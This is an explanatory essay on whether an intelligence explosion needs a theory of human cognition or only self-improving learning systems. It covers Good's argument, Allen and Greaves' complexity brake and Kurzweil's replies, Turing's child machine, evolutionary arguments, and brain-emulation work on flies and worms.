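# Whether an intelligence explosion needs a model of human cognition or only self-improving learning systems

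## What exactly is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) builds a better one, so that AI rapidly comes to far exceed human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for it in 1965, and philosophers and computer scientists have since debated whether it could happen and what could start it.

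Part of that argument is about whether science must understand how people think before machines can start runaway growth in intelligence. Some writers hold that it must. Others hold that systems which learn, and learn to learn better, could start that growth without such an understanding. The two camps are often arguing about different things, because "a model of human cognition" can mean several things. A model that engineers need to build the first capable machine might also be unnecessary afterwards.

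### The terms

A singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress outruns human prediction and control. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human affairs. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, but considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect.

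In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues for it mainly by extending exponential trends in technology, whereas Good reasoned from machines that design machines. Kurzweil lists a full understanding of human thinking among the things the Singularity will bring, not as a precondition for it.

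In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of "singularity": a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The dispute over human cognition is about the core sense. Many writers treat "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do when they describe a chain of events leading from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

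Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an improvement to AI raises its capacity to make further improvements, with or without people in the loop. A chess program that plays a million games against itself gets better at chess but not at building chess programs, so its gains do not compound in this way. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make this distinction with a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which "weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the "strong" kind improves the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. They treat the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

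A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. In training, an algorithm uses data or experience to adjust the program's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. A large language model is a learning system, usually with billions of parameters, that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing.

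### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

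The argument is conditional. It begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, and how anyone comes to have such a machine is a separate matter. Chalmers made this plain by splitting the reasoning into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will soon follow.
3. If there is AI of that kind, AI as far beyond the best human minds as they are beyond a mouse will soon follow.

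Good's reasoning supports the third premise, but it needs an assumption he did not spell out, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish from one generation to the next, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. None of these conditions concerns human psychology, so it seems that Good's explosion, once begun, could continue without a theory of how people think.

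Good thought that before an intelligence explosion could begin, the machine's designers would have to learn more about "the human brain or human thought or both," as he wrote in the second sentence of his paper. Much of the rest of the paper is about how the brain works. He adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons that fire together hold memories and meanings, and hoped it would make the brain less mysterious.

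He wanted more understanding than people had in 1965, but much less than a complete theory. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and its instructors to teach it by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they would teach a child. Engineers would not have to solve every problem of semantics, since the network could learn meanings for itself if they chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. They would find those parameters by successive approximation, using both theory and experiment. This is recognisably a learning system, although its designers would take hints from the brain.

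Good claimed to know nothing about the machines that would come after the first. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore contains both sides of the present dispute. Good could accept both because he applied them to different stages.

### Three things "a model" can mean

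A theory of human cognition is a scientific account of how human thought works, detailed enough to build from. A brain emulation is a working software copy of a brain, made by scanning the brain's parts and simulating them. An imitation of human output is a statistical model fitted to what people write, say or choose.

A theory of how a person adds 47 and 38 in her head would be that she adds seven and eight, holds the five, carries the one, and is most likely to make a mistake at the carry. An emulation would run a copy of her neurons, which would answer 85 without anyone having to know how. An imitation would be trained on many sums that people had worked out, and would give 85 as the most likely thing for a person to write next.

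In practice, a system can fit one of these definitions without fitting the others. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that emulating a brain requires many low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change state, but little understanding of the whole. The experimenters may or may not understand the behaviour that emerges. A large language model is first trained to imitate human output, and whether it also learns any of the mechanism behind that output is an empirical question. People using different definitions can therefore both be right when one says that current AI is already a model of human cognition and the other says that it contains no such model.

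Zhang and colleagues propose that complete, autonomous self-improvement requires introspection, by which they mean a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They support this with results from computability theory about programs that can obtain their own descriptions. Even if they are right, the system would need a model of itself, and it need not resemble a person.

### The first step and the later steps

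The first step is building AI that can do AI research, and the later steps are the improvements that this AI then makes. People carry out the first step, so the limits of their understanding directly affect it. In the later steps, machines do a growing share of the work, so human understanding matters less, unless machines can also make progress only by modeling human cognition.

The first step may also be narrower than "human-level AI" suggests. Chalmers pointed out that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better systems. He doubted that such systems would be easy to find, since humans are the clearest known example of that ability. But he also showed that the argument does not need general intelligence. Programming ability might be enough, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers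 still, and if other abilities improve along with it. In that case, the first step would not require a theory of the whole human mind.

Brain emulation shows why the two stages need separate answers. A faithful copy of a brain would give AI of roughly human ability, but past a certain point, making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent. Chalmers concluded that emulation alone does not lead beyond the human level. It could still help, because copies could run faster than brains, work in large groups, or be studied and modified. Learning systems look easier to extend, since their makers can improve the learning algorithm or train them for longer.

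The AI researcher Igor Aleksander held that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that people could build an emulation first and then work out the theory by experimenting on it. He added that artificial evolution and machine learning might take a route quite unlike that of human intelligence. The table compares these views with Good's.

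| Kind of model | Necessary for the first step? | Necessary for the later steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of human cognition | Yes, a complete one, if people are to design greater-than-human AI (Aleksander). Some further understanding, of brain or thought (Good). No (Chalmers). | Probably not: machines will devise their own principles, which nobody can guess (Good). |
| Brain emulation | No, though it would be enough for human-level AI (Chalmers). | No, and it would not be enough by itself (Chalmers). |
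| Imitation of human output | Open. Large language models begin from it, but another start might do. | Doubtful. Copying people gives no obvious way past them, so further gains would need some other source. |

In all six cells, "necessary" is a strong claim. Showing that a theory of human cognition is necessary means ruling out every route that does without one, and a single working route would refute the claim. Findings about the brain can be very useful to engineers without being necessary. A weaker form of the claim accepts that other routes exist but holds that they are too slow or too expensive to matter. Good made this kind of argument about emulation. He estimated that simulating every neuron would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and thought it unlikely that anyone would raise more than a small fraction of that.

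### What "unbounded" can mean

Runaway growth sounds like growth without limit, but the phrase covers very different curves. The most extreme reaches infinity in a finite time. In an example from Chalmers, each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10% more intelligent. By the calendar, the first round takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and

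2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Infinitely many generations would fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level. Chalmers did not expect this, because physics sets limits.

Under steady exponential growth, intelligence eventually passes any finite level but never becomes infinite. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and always takes the same time to arrive, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. Kurzweil expects faster growth, in which the growth rate itself increases, but he also says that growth rates will remain finite.

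Growth can also level off. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain is only about 21%, too small to count as an explosion. But intelligence may increase greatly before growth stops. Chalmers suggested a hundred times human intelligence as one possible mark of superintelligence, and at a constant 10% per generation the 49th generation would pass it. The claim in dispute requires only a large, finite gain over a short enough period, even if growth then stops, so proving that infinite growth is impossible would not refute it. Which of these patterns is realistic depends on how returns and generation times change from one generation to the next.

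All these figures require a scale on which "10% more intelligent" is meaningful. Chalmers conceded that the same argument could fail on a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricted it to measures that fit the ordinary idea of intelligence reasonably well.

### The main positions

Many machine-learning researchers think that general learning methods, given enough data and compute (the computation available for training models and running experiments), can take the first step towards an intelligence explosion without a theory of human cognition. Advocates of brain emulation think that copying a brain can replace the need for such a theory. Chalmers doubts that programmers will write an AI from scratch, but leaves open emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning. Vinge suspected that raising human intelligence with computers would be easier than working out what people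 are and then building machines to match. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can ever reproduce human thought. Other sceptics accept that AI may come to improve AI, but expect each gain to be harder to achieve than the last, so that the process slows down whatever its starting point. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a theory of human cognition has to come first, and that it becomes harder to extend as scientists learn more, an effect they called the complexity brake.

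## Why did Paul Allen hold that human cognition must be understood first?

In October 2011, Allen and Greaves published the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, mainly to dispute Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil bases that date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades, through several changes of technology, and he expects this to continue.

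Allen and Greaves objected that Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a generalisation about the past, not a physical law, so it could stop holding. They also argued that faster computers would not be enough, because nobody would know what program to run on them until scientists had worked out the basics of how people think.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning comes down to six steps:

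1. Running today's software faster would not bring about a singularity, so someone has to write more capable software.
2. Writing it requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and science has barely begun to acquire one.
3. Neuroscience could supply that understanding, but its discoveries come irregularly and the complexity brake slows them.
4. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a working copy requires knowledge of what the parts do as well as how they fit together.
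5. Building AI from scratch also requires major discoveries, and the complexity brake slows those too.
6. A singularity by 2045 is therefore very unlikely.

Allen and Greaves seem to have been undecided about whether AI built from scratch would still depend on a theory of human cognition. They wrote that nobody can create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but they also treated AI research as a separate route. AI Impacts' 2015 reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, makes it consistent by treating a detailed understanding of the brain as one of three ways to get the software, which means a theory of cognition is no longer strictly necessary.

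Another reading keeps more of the original claim. To explain why AI research was going slowly, Allen and Greaves pointed to things that people do easily and programs did badly, such as coping with uncertainty and using general knowledge in an unfamiliar context. They seem to have expected AI researchers to need a theory of this flexibility. On this reading, AI researchers would also have to understand human cognition, but they could study it through people's behavior instead of their neurons.

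Allen and Greaves cited past breakthroughs as evidence that major discoveries come irregularly. According to AI Impacts, their examples included long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated activity), the arrangement of the cortex in columns of cells, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself). They also argued that some breakthroughs of this size force scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled.

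### The complexity brake

Irregular progress can still be fast, but Allen and Greaves also argued that progress becomes harder as it goes on, which they called the complexity brake. They observed that scientists who study a natural system more deeply typically need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. They presented this as a pattern in the history of science and did not measure its strength, although later writers have tried to express it as an equation.

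The first mathematical models of the neuron, in the 1940s, treated it as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a far more complicated cell. Some neurons excite others and some inhibit them. They signal by whether they fire and by the pattern, strength and frequency of their activity. Many use various chemical messengers, and some use electrical currents. A single neuron in a maggot, which signals when the animal's body has stretched too far, has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. This complexity supports Allen and Greaves on the difficulty of neuroscience. It is weaker support for their view of AI, since artificial networks have become very capable while leaving most of this detail out.

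Allen's complexity brake also depends on how the parts of a system interact. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects it with an argument by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Koch argues that if every component might affect every other, analysing a system of more than roughly 100,000 components takes impractically long. The visual cortex in his example has two million neurons, which have about two trillion possible interactions even if only pairs are counted.

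Koch saw a possible solution in electronic circuits, where engineers group components into modules and then consider only how the modules affect one another. If the two million neurons formed 1,000 modules of 2,000 neurons each, there would be about two billion pairs of neurons within modules and half a million pairs of modules, which would reduce the total by a factor of about a thousand. The brake would be much weaker in a modular brain than in one where every part affects every other.

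### Birds, brains and copying

Allen and Greaves argued that even copying a brain would require a theory of how it works, so copying would not avoid the brake. They compared the task to simulating a bird's flight, in an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A programmer could not do this from a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy alone, because the diagram does not show how the parts work together. Similarly, a perfect map of a brain's neurons and connections would show where signals can travel, but not what each neuron does with them or how the connections change over time.

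The economist Robin Hanson replied that a sufficiently detailed emulation of a bird's body would fly. A century ago, engineers built aeroplanes because they found it much easier to work out the principles of flight than to simulate a bird in detail. Hanson attributed this to the tools they had. It does not follow that people must understand brains in the abstract before they can emulate them.

Readers discussed his reply in an online forum thread, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. One asked whether Hanson had underestimated what an emulation needs, since it would have to include the strengths of the connections as well as their layout. Another, who was studying brain wiring, agreed that the strengths matter, as does the way they change, but saw no reason to think engineers would be unable to solve these problems over the following 25 years.

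In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon argued that a singularity does not require understanding human cognition at all. He pointed out that scanning already lets people model systems they do not understand, and that the resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially. If thinking depends on a brain's pattern rather than its material, a detailed enough model would think, even if nobody knew how. Cannon accepted that a scan would have to capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure, and suggested that functional magnetic resonance imaging was making progress on this. That example is weak because the technique tracks changes in blood flow over seconds, in volumes that contain many thousands of neurons, whereas a single neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second.

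Even so, Hanson and Cannon seem to be right about the logic. A programmer who simulates a bird has to know how muscle contracts, how feathers bend and how air moves around them, but she does not need a theory of why birds stay up, because lift would appear in the simulation by itself. To establish that a theory of cognition has to come first, Allen and Greaves needed to show that copying requires a theory of the whole, but their example shows only that it requires knowledge of how the parts behave. Whether anyone can get that knowledge for brain emulation is a practical question.

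Kurzweil said that Allen had misdescribed his proposal. He proposed to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, then use the results to guide AI research, rather than copy the brain without understanding it. This put him closer to Allen than to Cannon, since he and Allen both expected knowledge of the brain to help. But Kurzweil saw it as a way to speed up AI, and added that much of the field had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

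The comparison with birds can also be used against Allen and Greaves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* applies present-day objections about the brain to early aircraft. A sceptic called Longs points out that birds flap while machines have propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces may be too crude to explain how a bird flies. Aeroplanes fly despite these differences. Their builders needed to know about lift and control, which they could study without a complete account of birds. If intelligence also has general principles, which the analogy does not show, AI researchers could find them without a theory of human thought.

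### How much information is in the design of a brain?

Kurzweil's most specific objection, in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), was about how much there is to understand. He read Allen as claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, which he called impossible. He also complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, written partly to answer critics who thought the brain too complicated. His argument starts from the genome, which he takes to contain the brain's whole inborn design.

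The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it carries at most two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes.

Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive (one sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times), so lossless compression would make it much shorter. Kurzweil has put the compressed size at about 50 million bytes, though Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier version of the argument, gives 23 million.

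The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Suppose that the genome listed them one by one. With about 100 billion neurons to choose from, identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 3,700 trillion bits ≈ 460 trillion bytes.

That is about nine million times the size of the compressed genome, which has one bit for every 250,000 connections. The exact compression figure hardly matters, because even the uncompressed genome is more than half a million times too small.

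Kurzweil concluded that the genome must specify processes that begin with some randomness and then organise themselves, and that the brain must be highly repetitive. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and added that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, repeats the same arrangement of neurons billions of times. If he is right, scientists need to understand a limited number of designs and how they vary, which is much easier than understanding 100 trillion connections individually. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that broadly sides with Allen, warns against judging the complexity of the cerebrum by that of the cerebellum. The caution is reasonable because the cerebrum includes the cortex, which language and planning depend on, and its circuits are less uniform than the cerebellum's.

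Biologists had raised a more serious objection the year before. A genome does not mark out each part of a brain as a blueprint does each part of a building. Only a living cell can use a genome, and the resulting brain depends on how proteins fold and interact, on neighbouring cells, on the growing body and on experience after birth. The best-known of these critics, P. Z. Myers (2010), added in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that Kurzweil had given no good reason for any date, whether one decade away or two.

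A short set of instructions can have results that are very hard to understand. In Rule 30, a procedure that the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram studied, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, so eight bits state the whole rule. Starting from one black cell, the colours down the middle of the pattern look random, and nobody has found a general way to predict them that takes much less work than running the procedure.

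The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, whose laboratory studies how genes encode the information to wire a brain, described a related problem in his field. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, he recalled that biologists had published more and more papers on individual genes and their roles in the brain, and he was somewhat unhappy with the resulting explosion of data.

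Kurzweil told his critics that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He agreed that scientists have to examine the brain itself, and used the genome only to estimate an upper limit on the complexity of its design. The argument holds up fairly well as a limit on the inborn part. A strict count would also include the machinery in the egg cell that reads the genome, but this is unlikely to make up a nine-million-fold shortfall. Kurzweil also accepted that experience and learning add a great deal of information, and said the same is true of AI systems.

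But the size of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. There are 2^400,000,000 different files of 50 million bytes, and no one can find the right one from its length alone. Kurzweil therefore has a good answer to the claim that every circuit has a separate design, but not to the complexity brake, which is about the difficulty of discovery.

Allen's argument may support the case for learning systems more than the case for neuroscience. If the genome mostly specifies how a brain grows and learns, a large part of what an adult knows must come from experience. An engineer might then need only a good enough learning procedure and enough data for training to produce the finished structure. Someone would still have to find that procedure, and the one in human brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

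### How slow is too slow?

Allen and Greaves were making a claim about timing. They supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" and allowed that AI research might lead to it, but they thought it would take a very long time. They expected people at the end of the century still to be wondering whether it was near. If progress were faster than expected, they would have to change their minds, but Penrose would not, because he denied that any computational machine could reproduce human thought.

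Kurzweil defended his timing by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall properties are highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one particle. He argued that individual technology projects are similarly unpredictable, but the overall trend in price and performance is regular. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers come under pressure to find another. This is a fair reply about computing, which has a long series of measurements, but it is less convincing about theories of the mind, which may depend on a handful of major discoveries and have no obvious unit of progress.

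Allen and Greaves had no such measure either. AI Impacts concluded that their essay gives too little support to evaluate its claims about rates of progress in brain science or AI, though it did not find the claims false. People with at least as much expertise disagreed with them, and settling the matter would take comparable measures of what each field had achieved and how fast it was moving. Without those measures, a reader cannot tell whether progress is too slow to reach the goal by a particular date.

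Whether the complexity brake rules out Kurzweil's date depends on how long the first discovery takes, as well as on how strong the brake is. Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs ten more discoveries and that the brake makes each take 20% longer than the one before. If the first takes one year, all ten take about 26 years, and researchers starting in 2011 would finish in about 2037, before Kurzweil's date. If the first takes two years, all ten take about 52 years, and they would finish in about 2063, after his date.

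### Who makes the discoveries?

*Existential risk from AI*, a web page that reprints parts of the essay, calls it "the complexity brake argument". The brake leads to a late date only if human scientists make the necessary discoveries, and do so at roughly the speed they always have. Allen and Greaves took this for granted. The brake makes each discovery harder, but how long a discovery takes also depends on how many researchers are working on it, how fast they think and what tools they have.

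The premise was natural in 2011, and for most of the history of neuroscience it was true. It is much less secure for AI, because AI research produces programs that may themselves be able to do research. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relied on this possibility. Allen and Greaves's argument therefore applies mainly to the first step, while people are still doing the research. It gives little reason to expect the later steps to be slow, since a harder problem may take less time if much faster researchers work on it.

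The premise could also fail before the first step is complete. Cannon noted that computers were already helping people scan and model brains in ways that human scientists could not manage alone. In the 52-year example, the first five discoveries take about 15 years and the last five about 37. If programs became useful enough after the fifth discovery to halve the time for each of the rest, the total would fall to about 33 years. This speedup would not require a weaker brake or a theory of human cognition.

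Allen and Greaves could have answered that a program needs something like human flexibility before it can give that much help. They thought existing AI was too brittle, and wrote that a medical program might contain a great deal of knowledge about the body and still be unable to infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. One participant in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, but suspected that by the time a program could make this inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Large language models now make such inferences routinely, so the example no longer supports Allen and Greaves. Their general worry about brittleness may still support them, because these models can fail in ways that a person would not.

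## Can people build a mind they do not understand?

Allen and Greaves assumed that someone has to work out what a mind does before anyone can write software that does it. The mathematician Alan Turing had described a way round this sixty years earlier. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he first estimated how long it would take to write the software by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits, and he himself wrote about a thousand digits a day:

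1,000 digits × 60 programmers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits.

Sixty programmers would therefore need about fifty years, provided they never threw anything away. Turing wanted a faster method.

### The child machine

Turing proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then to educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He thought educating the program might take about as much work as raising a human child.

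The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. Turing saw that this is a slow way to pass on knowledge, because a thousand rewards and punishments carry at most a thousand bits of information, so he also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language.

Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Schoolteachers are in much the same position. In ordinary programming, he thought, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

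Somebody still has to design the child machine, and Turing did not expect to get it right at the first attempt. He suggested building one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It ought to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Understanding speeds up this search but is not required for it. Turing had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Evolution had already produced minds, which was the best evidence that such a search could do so.

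### What evolution shows

Human intelligence evolved through variation and natural selection, a process that involves no understanding of intelligence and no intention to produce it. Chalmers and others have argued that if such a process can produce intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so too. At the least, the example refutes the claim that a mind can come only from someone who understands minds.

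The evolutionary argument does not show that engineers could get enough computing power to repeat evolution. An Alignment Forum page, *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, cites an estimate by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law to match the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computing power grew at that rate, it would double 50 times in a century, multiplying by about a million billion.

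A rough calculation shows why the requirement is so large. Suppose that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, which is a common estimate, and that each has the 100,000 or so neurons of a fruit fly. In a survey of attempts to copy brains, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost of simulating one mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second. At a million operations per neuron, simulating all the insects in real time would take

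10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons × 10⁶ operations = 10³⁰ operations a second.

Brains have existed for about half a billion years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the whole run would take roughly 10⁴⁶ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than ten billion times the age of the universe to complete it.

Engineers would probably not have to simulate all of evolution to produce a mind. Most of the computation would go to simulating insects that were under no particular pressure to become more intelligent, and in nature a slightly cleverer animal may die before it breeds. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, keep every improvement, and start from a program that already learns. Nobody knows how much computation these shortcuts would save.

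In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot infer the odds from Earth's history alone. If intelligence evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a trillion, engineers who repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly fail. They would need a trillion attempts on average, which would raise the total in the example from 10⁴⁶ operations to 10⁵⁸.

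Shulman and Bostrom looked for ways to rescue the argument, including cases where similar abilities evolved separately. Octopuses and crows are both good at solving problems, but their last common ancestor was probably something like a flatworm. People could have existed even if octopuses had been stupid, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. Getting from a simple nervous system to an octopus or a crow therefore does not seem extraordinarily unlikely. The final step to human intelligence might still be extraordinarily unlikely, since it happened only once, and so might the origin of the nervous system that all these animals inherited.

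The strength of the argument also depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. On one view, your existence is evidence that observers are common, which favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. On a rival view, it is not evidence of this, and how easily intelligence evolves remains much more uncertain.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation avoids this uncertainty because it starts from a brain that already works. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Finally, programmers write equations for the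 neurons and their connections, adjust them to match the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated body.

None of these stages requires a theory of how the animal thinks. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between an emulation and an imitation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, the model would probably make up something plausible. A true emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

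The most complete map of an adult brain so far is that of a fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software did the first tracing, and laboratories, professional proofreaders and volunteers around the world corrected it.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used this map to build a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron builds up charge from incoming signals, gradually loses it, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. When it fires, it makes each neuron it connects to more or less likely to fire, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. They took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work on flies, and used predictions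 of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

The researchers did not build in any account of how a fly decides to eat. Even so, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run, but in only one run out of 100 after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, so the result depended on the real wiring.

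Shiu and colleagues also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But always predicting no extension would have scored 87%, because most types do not cause it. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm.

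The researchers suggested reasons for some of the model's mistakes. All its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself changes nothing. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Its results are still good evidence that a model can reproduce a simple behaviour from the wiring and a few facts about the parts, without a theory of the behaviour. The researchers had chosen feeding and grooming because scientists already knew the inputs and outputs of those circuits, so the model might do much worse elsewhere in the brain.

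### Why is there still no complete emulation of a worm?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* looks much easier to copy. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work, and have since mapped about ten more worms. But Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had produced a complete emulation.

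One of the most advanced worm models, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons in a body with 96 muscles. It can crawl in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones, and estimated the properties of the rest by grouping similar neurons. The model does not learn, sleep, search for food or avoid things that have harmed it, as real worms do.

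The map leaves out much of what a builder needs to know. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. They found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would suggest. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Some of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

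The forty-year record looks worse than it is, partly because for most of that time researchers had the map but no good way to measure what the neurons did. They could not activate worm neurons with light until 2005, and no large dataset yet records at least 90% of a worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The comparison with the fly is also uneven, because the fly model had to predict particular responses, while the worm projects are trying to reproduce a whole moving animal. Many worm neurons also send graded signals instead of firing, so a simple firing rule suits them less well.

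The worm supports Allen and Greaves's claim that a wiring diagram is not enough to make a working copy. But, as in their bird example, the missing information is about the parts: how strong each connection is, how each neuron responds, and which chemicals reach it. A biologist could measure all of these without knowing why a worm turns left.

Some understanding may still be necessary to decide what to leave out. Nobody knows whether a faithful copy of a brain needs glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones or the shapes of individual molecules. A team would need to know which of these matter unless it had the budget to copy everything. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to settle this through experiments on worms, flies and young zebrafish before anyone tries to copy a mammal's brain.

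Mammals are harder to copy partly because of their size. The table, based mainly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how much researchers have mapped and modelled.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models do so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All of it | Crawl towards a chemical, using 136 neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | The whole brain | Predict responses in feeding and grooming |
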